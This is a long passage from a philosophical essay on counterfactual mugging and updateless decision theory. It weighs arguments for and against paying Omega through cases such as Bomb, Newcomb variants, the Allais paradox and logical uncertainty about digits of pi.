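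Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself, and he has defended the parallel view about randomising. Even if he is right, this ability would not help Nesov's agent, which had no notice of the deal. Meacham's objection also applies to defenders of paying. If a problem with binding is a different problem, they need an argument to connect "you would have bound yourself to pay" with this one.

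### Rewriting one's own decision procedure

In one such argument, the agent changes itself instead of signing a contract. Suppose that before the toss an agent can rewrite its decision procedure. A CDT or EDT agent that gives some probability to meeting Omega, and sees no offsetting disadvantage, would switch to a procedure under which it pays. Following its current procedure would therefore lead it to replace that procedure. A theory is reflectively consistent if agents who follow it would not want to switch to another, and a premise of the argument is that a theory is defective if it fails this test.

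Meacham discusses a version of the test called self-recommendation, a name he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. He first sets aside cases in which preferring a different rule doesn't show a flaw in the agent's current one. For example, an agent that knows a coin landed heads, but expects to forget this before it can bet, would prefer to follow the rule "always bet on heads". An agent may also expect its values to change, or expect to disobey its own rule. Even without these complications, he finds that EDT fails the test in the transparent Newcomb's problem and CDT fails it in Satan's Apple. Both fail it before Omega's toss for the same reason, if Omega has not yet made its prediction.

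Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove that some versions of UDT meet this condition. They are interested in whether an AI system that can edit its own code would keep its safeguards, but they also treat the condition as a general standard of rationality. They assume "policy fairness", meaning that an agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour across all situations, not on how it arrives at that behaviour. So for any policy that involves rewriting oneself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and expected utility but no rewriting. Since UDT1.1 chooses the best of all policies, it never has a reason to prefer one that involves rewriting.

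Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. UDT1, which makes each choice as it arises, is a more realistic test. To prove a similar result for UDT1, they need stronger assumptions, including that the agent can judge the value of a future choice as well as if it already knew what it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present all their proofs as sketches.

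Passing this test does not guarantee that an updateless agent pays Omega. The best procedure to install depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet, as No-mega showed. Schwarz makes a similar point with Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1 million in the opaque box if she finds that the agent would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and leaves it empty otherwise. Everyone takes both boxes when facing this demon, but someone committed to one-boxing in the ordinary problem leaves with $1,000 and a committed two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000. The demon responds only to how agents would behave, so policy fairness does not exclude her. A commenter replied that people reward trustworthiness all the time and that demons of this kind are rare. That may well be so, but the argument for installing a one-boxing or paying procedure has to include this empirical claim.

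The timing of the change matters more. Suppose, contrary to Nesov's stipulation, that an agent has just seen tails and expects Omega to return tomorrow for one more toss. The agent can rewrite its procedure now, before Omega predicts what it will do tomorrow.

| Procedure installed after seeing tails | Today | Expected tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both times | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay whenever asked | −$100 | +$4,950 | +$4,850 |
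| Refuse today, pay if asked tomorrow | $0 | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |

A CDT or EDT agent would install the last procedure, which pays in future cases but refuses the current request. Judged from before both tosses, paying whenever asked is worth $9,900 and the procedure with the exception only $4,950, but only an agent that is already updateless has a reason to judge from that point. Reflective consistency is therefore a good argument for becoming a payer before the toss, but it doesn't extend to the case Nesov described, where the toss has already happened.

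### The missing premise

To conclude that an agent should pay, and not just become a payer, we must also assume that an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever had the opportunity. The best case for this premise is that signing a contract makes a plan easier to carry out but no better. An agent told of the deal in time would sign because paying was already the better policy. Nesov's agent faced the same odds and payoffs, and differed only in learning of the deal too late to sign. Omega's prediction concerned what the agent would do without a contract. If a rational agent needs a contract to carry out the policy it would have judged best, its way of making decisions seems to be at fault.

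Meacham defends a similar position against the complaint that an agent should act on its current credences, not its initial ones. He answers that if the complaint is that paying does not maximise expected utility by the agent's current credences, it assumes the standard theory that is in dispute. He is right, but this gives no independent reason to act on initial credences. His own test for a decision rule is whether it gives intuitively correct advice. That test favours his rule in Satan's Apple, where hardly anyone wants Eve to be expelled. It supports paying Omega much less, since even Nesov grants that paying looks absurd at the time.

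The philosophers who most firmly deny that a commitment never made can bind hold that a decision theory should tell an agent how to use the control it has. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* defends this view in discussing Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case, the transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent chooses its boxes and then, before seeing what is inside, must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. An agent that trusts the predictor will bet that she was right. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the agent first takes one box and expects $125 altogether. If it had taken both boxes and bet against the predictor, it would have ended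 up with $50 more whatever she had predicted.

Schwarz does not think the agent has made a mistake. When it chooses its boxes, it has no direct control over its later bet, and when it bets, it can no longer change which boxes it took, so the plan worth $50 more was never one of its options. He compares the agent to someone in a prisoner's dilemma who would have liked to defect while their partner cooperated, but could not make the partner cooperate. He argues that evaluating whole plans distorts the agent's situation because it treats the agent as if it controlled its choices at other times.

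This point needs some adjustment before it applies to counterfactual mugging. Ahmed's agent gets into trouble because it makes two choices and cannot make them together. Nesov's agent makes only one choice, which settles its whole policy, so nobody can say that the policy of paying is beyond its control. But the agent cannot make the coin have landed heads, and the policy earns its $10,000 only if it did. A critic can therefore say that on tails the agent controls nothing that matters to it except whether it loses $100. A defender of paying has to argue that the heads branch still matters, and a commitment the agent never made does not show this.

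*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an attempt to keep most of the updateless advice without this premise. It invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who has made it pays Omega out of loyalty to their past self, and can readily admit that paying is irrational at the time.

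The post applies this to a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor, now dead, has left an agent two transparent boxes, and the agent must take one. Taking the right-hand box covers the room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb if the predictor expected the agent to take the right-hand one, and is otherwise empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box. Beforehand, it would have accepted that tiny risk of burning to death to avoid the cleaning, so an agent that has made the great commitment takes the left-hand box and dies. The post leaves open whether any human being could do this. This defence of paying Omega has the advantage of relying on a commitment the agent has actually made, but it therefore offers nothing to an agent that meets Omega without having made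 one.

### Resolute choice and constrained maximisation

Philosophers have long defended sticking to a plan that no longer looks best. In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, it can be rational to carry out a plan even when one of its steps, taken by itself, has become harmful. David Gauthier's constrained maximiser keeps its agreements with others who will keep theirs, even when it would gain by breaking them. In both theories, the agent's earlier plan or agreement gives it a reason to follow through, even if no contract forces it to.

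Meacham notes that McClennen's and Gauthier's theories can be stricter than his own cohesive decision theory. They can require Eve to stop taking pieces of apple, at least if she has planned or committed herself to stopping at a particular point, while his only permits her to stop. But his theory does not require the agent to have planned anything, or to have foresight or willpower.

The kinds of agent differ in how much preparation they need before they will pay Omega on tails. The table assumes that any binding or resolution came before Omega's prediction, that resolute choice can cover a general plan as well as a specific one, and that a resolute agent with no relevant plan chooses as CDT or EDT recommends. It uses the evidential version of the cohesive rule.

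| The agent's position before the toss | CDT or EDT | Resolute choice | Cohesive decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the deal and bound itself to pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Knew of the deal and only resolved to pay | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Did not know of the deal, but had resolved to pay in any such case | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Did not know of the deal and had resolved nothing | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

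Nesov's agent is in the last row. Constrained maximisation doesn't help it either, because the agent and Omega made no agreement before the toss that the agent could honour. Someone can therefore accept much of what McClennen and Gauthier say about plans and promises and still refuse to pay. The updateless position is more radical than theirs because it gives a plan nobody made the same authority as one the agent adopted.

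### Four motivations

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a 2023 LessWrong post, considers why someone who does not already follow UDT might act as if they did. It grants that the updateless choice is, to a first approximation, bad by the agent's current standards, so the agent needs an independent reason to make it. Three of the four possible reasons the post examines could apply to an agent that Omega approaches without warning.

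A general commitment made in advance, like the great commitment, is the exception. The post calls an agent "Son of X" if it began with an ordinary theory X and then committed itself to whatever policy X favoured at that moment. This commitment gives the agent no reason to pay if Omega arrives before the agent makes it. If the agent makes it after Omega's prediction but before Omega's request, whether the agent pays depends on the starting theory. Son of CDT refuses because its commitment could not have caused the prediction, but Son of EDT can still pay because its commitment is evidence of what Omega had predicted.

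An agent might instead care directly about what happens in the heads branch. It then needs no earlier commitment, because it gives up $100 for something it wants now. An orthodox CDT agent cannot reason this way, since its payment causes nothing in the other branch. In the post's argument, the agent must also give enough credence to a world in which its counterpart really did see heads. Nesov made his coin deterministic to rule out such a world, so in his version the agent would have to care about a merely possible person.

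The agent may also be a simulation, since Omega may have to simulate the agent to predict it. A simulated agent would also see tails and a request for $100, and by paying it would win the real agent $10,000. Suppose the agent cares only about the real agent's money and gives probability s to being the simulation. Paying is then better if s × $10,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $100, or when s is above about 1 percent. This argument applies even to a CDT agent with no warning. But it changes the case, because Omega would be telling the simulation something false, and Nesov's Omega never lies. The post lists other difficulties. A simulation that uses little computation might not behave like the original. Omega might also simulate an agent that reasons in the same way but wants something else, such as staplers instead of paperclips. That agent would have no interest in making the original richer.

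The remaining option is to reject the alternatives to UDT one at a time. CDT, for example, takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and EDT gives in to certain kinds of blackmail. According to the post, the best objection of this kind is that updating theories need a view about how to reason from the fact that one exists, and the available views, combined with CDT or EDT, can lead an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. An agent persuaded by this could pay Omega without a prior commitment, though it would still have to decide which prior to use. The post leaves open whether the updating theories can be repaired.

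## Whether gains in the other branch should count

When Omega asks for the $100, the agent knows that the coin landed tails and that nobody will receive the $10,000. A person who gives to charity also gets nothing back, but somebody else is better off. The agent's willingness to pay could have benefited only the agent, and only if the coin had landed heads. Refusers think this settles the matter, because a gain that nobody will receive is no reason to give anything up.

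Someone can hold this view and still accept much updateless advice. Abram Demski, who drew the distinction between all-upside and mixed-upside cases, points out that a decision theory can handle the all-upside cases correctly without recommending that the agent pay Omega. He suspects that mixed-upside cases need a different mechanism. He expects good general guarantees to be possible where the agent making the choice gains, but only compromise in cases like Omega's request, because the claim that paying has the higher expected value depends entirely on the agent's prior. An argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem therefore does not by itself justify paying Omega.

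### The same offer on both sides of the coin

One attempt to close this gap gives the payer a reward in the branch where it pays. Chris Leong and another LessWrong contributor, cousin_it, each thought of a symmetric version of the problem, now called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses the coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then hands over $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The agent now has a choice on both sides, so there are four policies:

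| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on tails | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only on heads | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays is certain to end with $9,900, and one that always refuses ends with nothing. But an agent that treats its answers on the two sides as unrelated refuses on both, because if its answer on the other side is held fixed, paying on this side costs $100 and gains nothing.

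Cousin_it could not think of a case in which the agent that ignores the other branch is certain to get more. No such case exists if the results depend only on the agent's policy. A policy that did better in every branch would also have the higher expected value before the toss, so an updateless agent would follow it.

The second row of the table is the payer's row in Nesov's original problem. Someone who pays on both sides does better on tails than that payer only because Omega also rewards them on tails, which Nesov's Omega doesn't do. A critic of Leong's argument made this point on LessWrong. The critic said that the agent in the symmetric version pays for its own benefit and need not care about its counterpart, because its answer on tails is linked to its answer on heads, which Omega has predicted and will reward. Leong agreed that paying in the symmetric version doesn't commit anyone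 to paying in the original.

Leong still thought the symmetric version refuted a principle behind many refusals, that an agent should consider only possibilities consistent with what it knows. The critic denied this too, because an agent on tails knows how the coin landed but not what it would have done on heads, and its present choice is good evidence about that. The critic compared the two sides to a twin prisoner's dilemma in which one cell has green walls and the other blue. An EDT agent can treat its choice as evidence in this way. If paying on tails raises the probability that it would have paid on heads by more than one percentage point, the payment is worth more than $100 to it.

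Leong suggested charging $200 on one side and $100 on the other, so that the agent could not infer one answer from the other. This hardly helps, because most agents willing to pay $100 for $10,000 would also pay $200, and a difference of just over two percentage points is enough to justify the higher price. The symmetric version is a problem for CDT, which recommends refusing on both sides. But it is no objection to someone who pays there to gain the $9,900 and refuses when Omega offers nothing on tails.

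In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong replaced the reward with a penalty. Omega predicts what the agent would do on the other side of the coin, seals the prediction in an envelope, and then asks for $1. If the prediction is a refusal, Omega does $1 million of damage. One reader answered that his other self did not exist, so he would refuse and nobody would punish him. Others replied that he had just told Omega what to write in the envelope. The envelope is in the actual branch, and its contents affect the agent there. On tails in Nesov's problem, Omega may also have made a prediction, but nothing that happens to the agent depends on it.

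### Guaranteed payoffs and the bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) generalizes the refuser's reasoning into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain about the state of the world and about what each act would bring, it should choose the act that brings the most utility. It doesn't need to calculate expected utility, because each act has only one possible outcome. When the coin has landed tails, the agent knows the outcomes of paying Omega and of refusing, so the principle recommends refusing.

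MacAskill illustrates the principle with Bomb, the original version of the bomb-and-glitter case. In Bomb, taking the right-hand box, Right, costs $100 instead of covering the room in glitter, and the predictor, now dead, simulated the agent to make her prediction. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in the left-hand box, Left, which would otherwise be empty. Her error rate is again one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

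CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's decision function output "Left", the simulation would have done so too, and the predictor would have put no bomb there. Evaluated before the prediction, a policy of taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, while a policy of taking Right loses $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless dying is worse than losing $10²⁶.

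MacAskill considers this worse than any advice that CDT or EDT gives, and a blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), endorses his critique. MacAskill anticipates the objection that careful reasoners are never completely certain of anything. He replies that one could restate the principle for agents that are nearly certain, and that on some accounts of evidence, an agent is certain of whatever its evidence includes.

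Wei Dai noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves that box empty. In the one case in a trillion trillion where she errs, the agent sees the bomb and pays $100 to avoid it. UDT recommends this policy, so the conflict arises only if the simulation also sees a bomb.

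Demski defends the choice of Left in that version in his comments on MacAskill's critique. He compares the agent to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. He argues that a decision problem should include a definite account of how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under that whole arrangement. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends Left by appealing to the link between agent and predictor, which both depend on the same decision procedure. This link explains why an agent that would take Left almost never meets a bomb. But the comparison with the gambler is incomplete, because the gambler decides before the result is known, while MacAskill's agent has already met a bomb and is still deciding. The two sides disagree about whether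 the agent should then choose as if it were deciding beforehand.

The defence of taking Left in Bomb does not carry over unchanged to counterfactual mugging. The fatal branch in Bomb is so improbable that a defender can almost dismiss it, whereas the coin will land tails for half of the payers Omega approaches. If the predictor is perfect, a defender can even call Bomb inconsistent, since an agent that takes Left would never find a bomb there. Counterfactual mugging cannot be called inconsistent on the same grounds, because Omega asks both payers and refusers for the money. However, the payer loses $100 and not its life, so the case lacks much of the horror that gives Bomb its force.

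### Acts and the agents who perform them

Defenders of FDT often argue that agents who follow it end up with more. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents one compares. Suppose someone can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares advise refusal because blackmailers tend to leave refusers alone. Schwarz answers that the person is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better.

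We can count the results of Omega's offer in the same two ways. If Omega approaches a thousand payers and a thousand refusers, about five hundred of each will see tails. The payers as a group gain roughly $4.95 million and the refusers gain nothing. But among the people Omega asks for money, every refuser is $100 ahead of every payer. Schwarz thinks we should ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, rather than average over a population. Refusing does better by that test, although he admits he can't prove that his test is the better one. Choosing between the tests amounts to choosing between the ex ante and ex post calculations, so neither test can be neutral evidence about which calculation to use.

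Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT does badly by what looks like its own standard. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children. Followers of CDT in his position don't have children, and they live much better lives. Giving up his happiness has no effect on whether the man exists, just as giving up $100 cannot get the payer a prize that it already knows it cannot have.

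MacAskill's explanation is that defenders of FDT confuse the question of which act is right with the question of which sort of agent it is best to be. He would have CDT answer the two separately. It can then be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma even if it is best to be someone who cooperates, for example because other people can tell who is cooperative and treat them accordingly. On this view, it is best before Omega's toss to be someone who pays, but paying on tails is still the wrong act. MacAskill sees no contradiction in this, since a disposition worth having can produce an irrational act.

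MacAskill adds that the best disposition depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, nobody should want their child to become one. A defender of paying can accept this, because an updateless agent also consults its prior about the world before choosing a policy. But the defender cannot accept judging the disposition separately from the act. In Nesov's case, the policy of paying consists only of handing over $100 when Omega asks, so MacAskill has to approve of the policy while condemning the only act that carries it out. This is uncomfortable, but people make similar judgments elsewhere. One may be glad to have a friend who would never break a promise and still think that keeping a particular promise was a mistake.

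### Looking only at what can still happen

Guaranteed Payoffs covers only choices made under certainty. Decision theorists have long debated a broader requirement, that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The economist Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) made this requirement central to the debate. Many writers call it consequentialism, but that word also names a family of moral theories, so "separability" is clearer here.

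As Ihor Kendiukhov explains in *On The Independence Axiom*, Hammond proved that an agent that satisfies separability and always carries out its plans must also satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory. According to this axiom, an agent that prefers one gamble to another keeps that preference when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

A puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows why it matters whether gains in the other branch count. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets. If it is one of eleven particular tickets, they can choose between €1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of €5 million. The other eighty-nine tickets pay €1 million in the first situation and nothing in the second. Many people plan to take the certain million in the first situation and to gamble in the second. But once one of the eleven tickets is drawn,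 both situations offer the same options. Someone with these plans who considers only what can still happen must choose the same way in both situations, and so will break one of the plans. A trader who knows this can charge them a fee to adopt that plan and another to abandon it.

One could give up the plans, as people with different preferences would. But according to *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, the most common response to Hammond has been to keep the plans and give up separability. Machina (1989) gives the best-known defence of this response in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. He argues that a risk the agent has borne remains relevant even if it does not materialise. Having borne it can affect what is worth having next, much as eating the first course of a meal can.

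In a familiar example, a parent has one sweet and two children, and thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to give the sweet to either child outright. The daughter wins the toss. If only the future counted, the parent would face the original choice again, would still prefer tossing, and would never stop. Sensible parents give the daughter the sweet and tell the son that he had his chance. It is hard to argue that such a parent is irrational by their own standards. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if people value features of a gamble for their own sake, and not merely as a means to its outcomes, we cannot show that they are irrational by pointing to where their choices lead.

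Machina's argument allows for paying Omega but doesn't fully justify it. The parent cares about the earlier toss because it affects how two real children have been treated. Nesov's agent cares only about money, and on tails, having once had a chance of $10,000 does not make $100 any less worth keeping. Another difference favours paying, because the agent's answer on tails determines what Omega would have done on heads, whereas the parent's choice now has no effect on what would have happened had the toss gone the other way.

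This second difference can be put in symbols. Let f be a policy, and let u_T and u_H be the results on tails and on heads. In an ordinary decision, the result in each branch depends on what the agent does in that branch:

V(f) = ½ · u_T(f(tails)) + ½ · u_H(f(heads))

The agent can maximise each term separately, so planning in advance and choosing afterwards lead to the same acts. In counterfactual mugging, the answer on tails appears in both terms:

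V(f) = ½ · u_T(f(tails)) + ½ · u_H(f(tails))

On tails, an agent that looks only ahead maximises the first term and ignores the second, which is worth $5,000 to a payer.

The formulas also answer an objection MacAskill makes to judging choices by the prior. If someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tried both and liked hummus better, MacAskill thinks they surely should not choose avocado just because it looked better in advance. Demski replies that the best policy under the prior was always to choose whichever sandwich they turned out to like better. What they would eat if they preferred avocado has no effect on how their lunch tastes now, so the first formula applies and updating is harmless.

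Counterfactual mugging challenges separability differently from the Allais case, because Omega's prediction links the two branches. Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defends separability, has replied to a proposal that agents who cannot rank every pair of options should give it up to avoid money-losing trades. Such agents could equally well avoid these trades by ranking every pair. Nesov's agent already ranks every option and satisfies independence when it compares policies, but its plan still conflicts with what it would choose by looking only ahead. This is consistent with Hammond's theorem, because the payer satisfies the independence axiom and drops one of the theorem's two premises. But in this case an expected utility maximiser cannot satisfy both premises at once, as it usually can.

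Whether the link between the branches defeats separability depends on why one accepted separability. The link undermines the view that looking ahead never makes one do worse by the standards of one's own plan, but it doesn't affect the view that outcomes which can no longer occur don't matter. A refuser can agree that the answer on tails determines what would have happened on heads, and still say that this doesn't matter now that the coin has landed tails.

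In Hammond's framework, anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret or the way the agent reached it, must count as part of the consequences. A defender of paying could therefore include "what I would have received on heads" among the consequences, and paying would then satisfy separability. But an agent that cares only about money it actually receives has no reason to include it.

Giving up separability may also create a problem for those who defend paying. Scott Garrabrant, whom Leong quotes, holds that every argument he knows for maximising expected utility assumes that agents stop caring about possibilities they have observed not to occur. If he is right, an updateless agent loses the usual justification for the expected-value calculation that gave $4,950. With terms as generous as Omega's, nearly any sensible way of ranking gambles would still favour a policy of paying,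 but with less generous terms the agent would need another reason to rely on the average.

### Values that favour one's own branch

Wei Dai has suggested that the disagreement may be about values. UDT, as he formulated it, assigns utility to complete histories of the world. A history includes everything that happens to everyone, but it doesn't identify any of those people as "me". An agent with such a utility function therefore cannot prefer its own welfare to that of an exact copy merely because the welfare is its own. Dai calls the values this rules out indexical, after words like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them.

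In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Dai applies this to the version of Bomb in which the simulation also sees a bomb. The agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, its choice hardly matters to it, because the simulation will end as soon as it chooses, but if it is the real person, taking Left will burn it to death. An agent that cares only about itself, whichever of the two it is, should therefore take Right. UDT can't give that answer, because it counts the benefit to the real person when the simulation chooses Left. Dai concludes that MacAskill's argument works for agents with indexical values, and that humans plausibly have such values.

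Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes, so choosing Right only shows that they missed the chance to commit. Dai replied that the person could say they had made no such commitment. He thought Right was the rational choice given their values, and did not know how to answer them unless those values were themselves mistaken. The commenter then suggested that the person could adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only copies who have already seen the bomb. Dai agreed that this was possible, but thought it would replace the person's selfishness with a stranger kind, and that they might reasonably want to think about it first.

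In a later exchange about Meacham's cohesive theory, Dai extended the diagnosis to intuitions about counterfactual mugging, but the two cases differ. In Bomb, the agent favours one of two individuals who both exist. In counterfactual mugging, when the coin lands tails, Omega has created no second individual to compete for the $100, and an agent who refuses to pay favours the actual branch over one that is not actual. Many refusers would deny that this is a special kind of selfishness. They would say that they wanted money before the toss and still want it, and that only their knowledge of where they can get it has changed. An updateless agent instead treats the probability of one half for heads as a measure of how much the heads branch matters, so seeing tails gives it no reason to care less about that branch.

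The two descriptions recommend different acts, and it is hard to think of an observation that could decide between them. Dai is unsure whether indexical values are philosophically justified. He thinks they are probably undesirable in artificial agents, whose designers can choose what the agents value, and that UDT's inability to represent them therefore matters less there. Gustafsson, by contrast, sees no reason why consequentialism should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

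If Dai is right, whether an agent on tails should pay depends on how much it values gains in the heads branch. Let k be the weight it gives to a dollar in that branch, compared with a dollar in its own. Paying is better if k × $10,000 is more than $100, which means k must be more than 0.01. An updateless agent that initially considered the coin fair has k = 1, and an agent that cares only about its own branch has k = 0. An agent that would give up at most $1 for a merely possible self to gain $50 has k = 0.02, so it should pay.

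## Which state of knowledge the policy is judged from

The expected gain of $4,950 is correct for someone who knows what Omega is offering but not how the coin landed. Nesov's agent is never in that position, because it learns of the offer and the result in the same conversation. Before that, it knew too little to calculate the gain. "The best policy before the toss" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify which earlier state of knowledge to take the probabilities from.

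The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, points out that an agent may never have known everything it should now remember and nothing it should now forget. To reach the $4,950 figure, the agent has to remember Omega's terms but forget that the coin landed tails. If it was never in that state of knowledge, someone has to construct it. Meacham's cohesive theory faces a similar difficulty, since he was uneasy about treating the credences an agent literally had first as its initial ones.

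In Nesov's case, any prior that gives heads more than about 1 percent favours paying, so it rarely matters which prior is used to judge the policy. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), the LessWrong contributor MBlume makes the prior matter more by setting equal stakes. An urn contains one marble, either red or blue. If it is blue, Omega asks for 1,000 units of utility, and if it is red, Omega gives 1,000 units to anyone who would have paid. An agent with credence r in red expects 1,000 × (2r − 1) units from the policy of paying, so it should pay only if r is above one half.

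Suppose the agent has been investigating the marble for years. At twenty it thought red was 60 percent likely, which would make paying a gain of 200 units. At thirty it thought red was 40 percent likely, which would make paying a loss of 200. In MBlume's story, other people have also been running a prediction market on the colour without the agent's knowledge, and Omega now produces a chart of the prices. MBlume asks which of these numbers belongs in the calculation. One reader answered that the agent should use its current belief, but Omega has just said that the marble is blue, so the agent would refuse to pay. Another said that what Omega reveals about the colour doesn't count, and compared the difficulty to hindsight bias in legal practice, where a court has to judge how a risk looked before the harm occurred. This rules out the agent's latest credence but leaves open which earlier one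 to use.

### Judging from before Omega appears

An agent could also judge the policy before it knows which predictor it will meet. It then has to account for No-mega, the rival predictor who rewards refusers, and paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about 33 percent. If both predictors offer the same prize R and the payment is C, the threshold is (R − C)/(3R − C). Raising R hardly helps the payer, since the threshold always stays below one third. If only No-mega's prize rises, the threshold falls quickly. When No-mega offers $1 million, a half-percent chance of meeting it is enough to make refusing the better policy.

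In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, defenders of paying replied that Omega, unlike No-mega, has actually appeared. This reasoning is sound for an agent that updates, but such an agent will still refuse to pay because it has also updated on the coin landing tails.

A fully updateless agent cannot use the reply without further justification. Omega's appearance is an observation, just as tails is, so an agent that conditions on the first needs a reason not to condition on the second. The agent also cannot dismiss No-mega as irrelevant. Dai's procedure lets an agent ignore possibilities in which its present answer makes no difference, but No-mega pays according to what the agent would say to Omega, so the agent's answer to Omega affects what it receives in a world where it meets No-mega.

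Other commenters offered a reply that does not rely on updating. If No-mega is possible, so is a being that pays $10,000 to anyone who would pay Omega. Let o, n and m be the prior probabilities of meeting Omega, No-mega and this third being. Paying is then the better policy when

n − m < 0.495 × o

If the two rivals are equally probable, they cancel out and only Omega's offer matters. This argument keeps the agent updateless, but it works only if the rivals' probabilities are nearly equal. All three probabilities may be tiny, and if o is one in a billion, a difference of half that between the other two is enough to reverse the advice. The commenter who had questioned which predictor to expect did not think they would meet either Omega or No-mega, could not rule out fallible human versions of both, and declined to commit either way.

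### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Nesov's follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega says it has calculated that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. An even digit plays the role of tails, so Omega asks for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that pays when the digit is even. An agent that has never calculated the digit might consider odd and even equally likely, in which case the policy of paying again has an expected gain of $4,950. This uncertainty is logical because the answer already follows from what the agent knows, and enough calculation would settle it.

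Carlsmith uses a digit of pi in his version to make it harder to defend paying by appealing to a counterpart in another quantum branch or possible world. Even Nesov's deterministic coin could have landed heads, in the sense that a world with slightly different starting conditions contains no contradiction, whereas a world in which the 10,000th digit of pi is odd does. Carlsmith allows that the appeal may still work, since one can ask how Omega came to pick that digit.

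The earlier state of knowledge is also harder to identify when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent could not have worked out how the coin would land just by thinking, so even a perfect reasoner could have given heads a probability of one half. But a reasoner strong enough to see the digits of pi immediately never had a prior in which the 10,000th digit might be odd. For that reasoner, the branch with the prize has a probability of zero from the start, and the policy of paying is worth −$100 even by an updateless calculation. A weaker reasoner with the same evidence and values should pay. The updateless advice therefore depends on how good the agent was at arithmetic at the moment we choose to judge from.

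It is also less clear what Omega predicts. Suppose the digit is odd, so Omega is deciding whether to award the prize. The agent has a program that calculates the digit and hands over $100 only if the result is odd. If Omega simply runs this program, the program pays and the agent collects $10,000. But Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, so this agent would never have paid. To prevent this, Nesov has Omega alter the program before running it, replacing the result of the parity check with "even". The altered program does not pay, so Omega withholds the prize.

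A commenter asked what Omega should do if the fact were that 0 is even. The commenter argued that a program has no definite behaviour "if 0 were odd", so the result would depend on how Omega chose to alter the program, and no way of making decisions could be reflectively consistent against every possible Omega. This problem does not arise if Omega asks what the agent would do on being told that the digit is even, because Omega can then run the unaltered program with that message as input. Nesov replied that knowledge about a distant digit of pi is fairly isolated in an agent's mind, so it can be changed without changing the rest, whereas the parity of 0 affects almost everything. He thought that altering the parity of 0 was much harder but not different in principle. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) raises a problem even for pi. If the agent always checks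 the digit for itself, "what it would do after verifying that the digit is even" has no definite answer when the digit is odd, because a correct check would show that it is odd.

The same post contains the best argument for paying anyway. It imagines an AI that cannot yet calculate the digit and has to write a successor program with enough computing power to do so. The successor will face Omega, and the AI will receive whatever the successor wins or loses. The AI decides only whether the successor pays when asked. Choosing "pay" is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and an AI that bets on unknown digits at all will accept. If a decision theory should do what it would have arranged in advance, the AI should also pay when it faces Omega itself. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* draws the uncomfortable conclusion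 that the AI must keep paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

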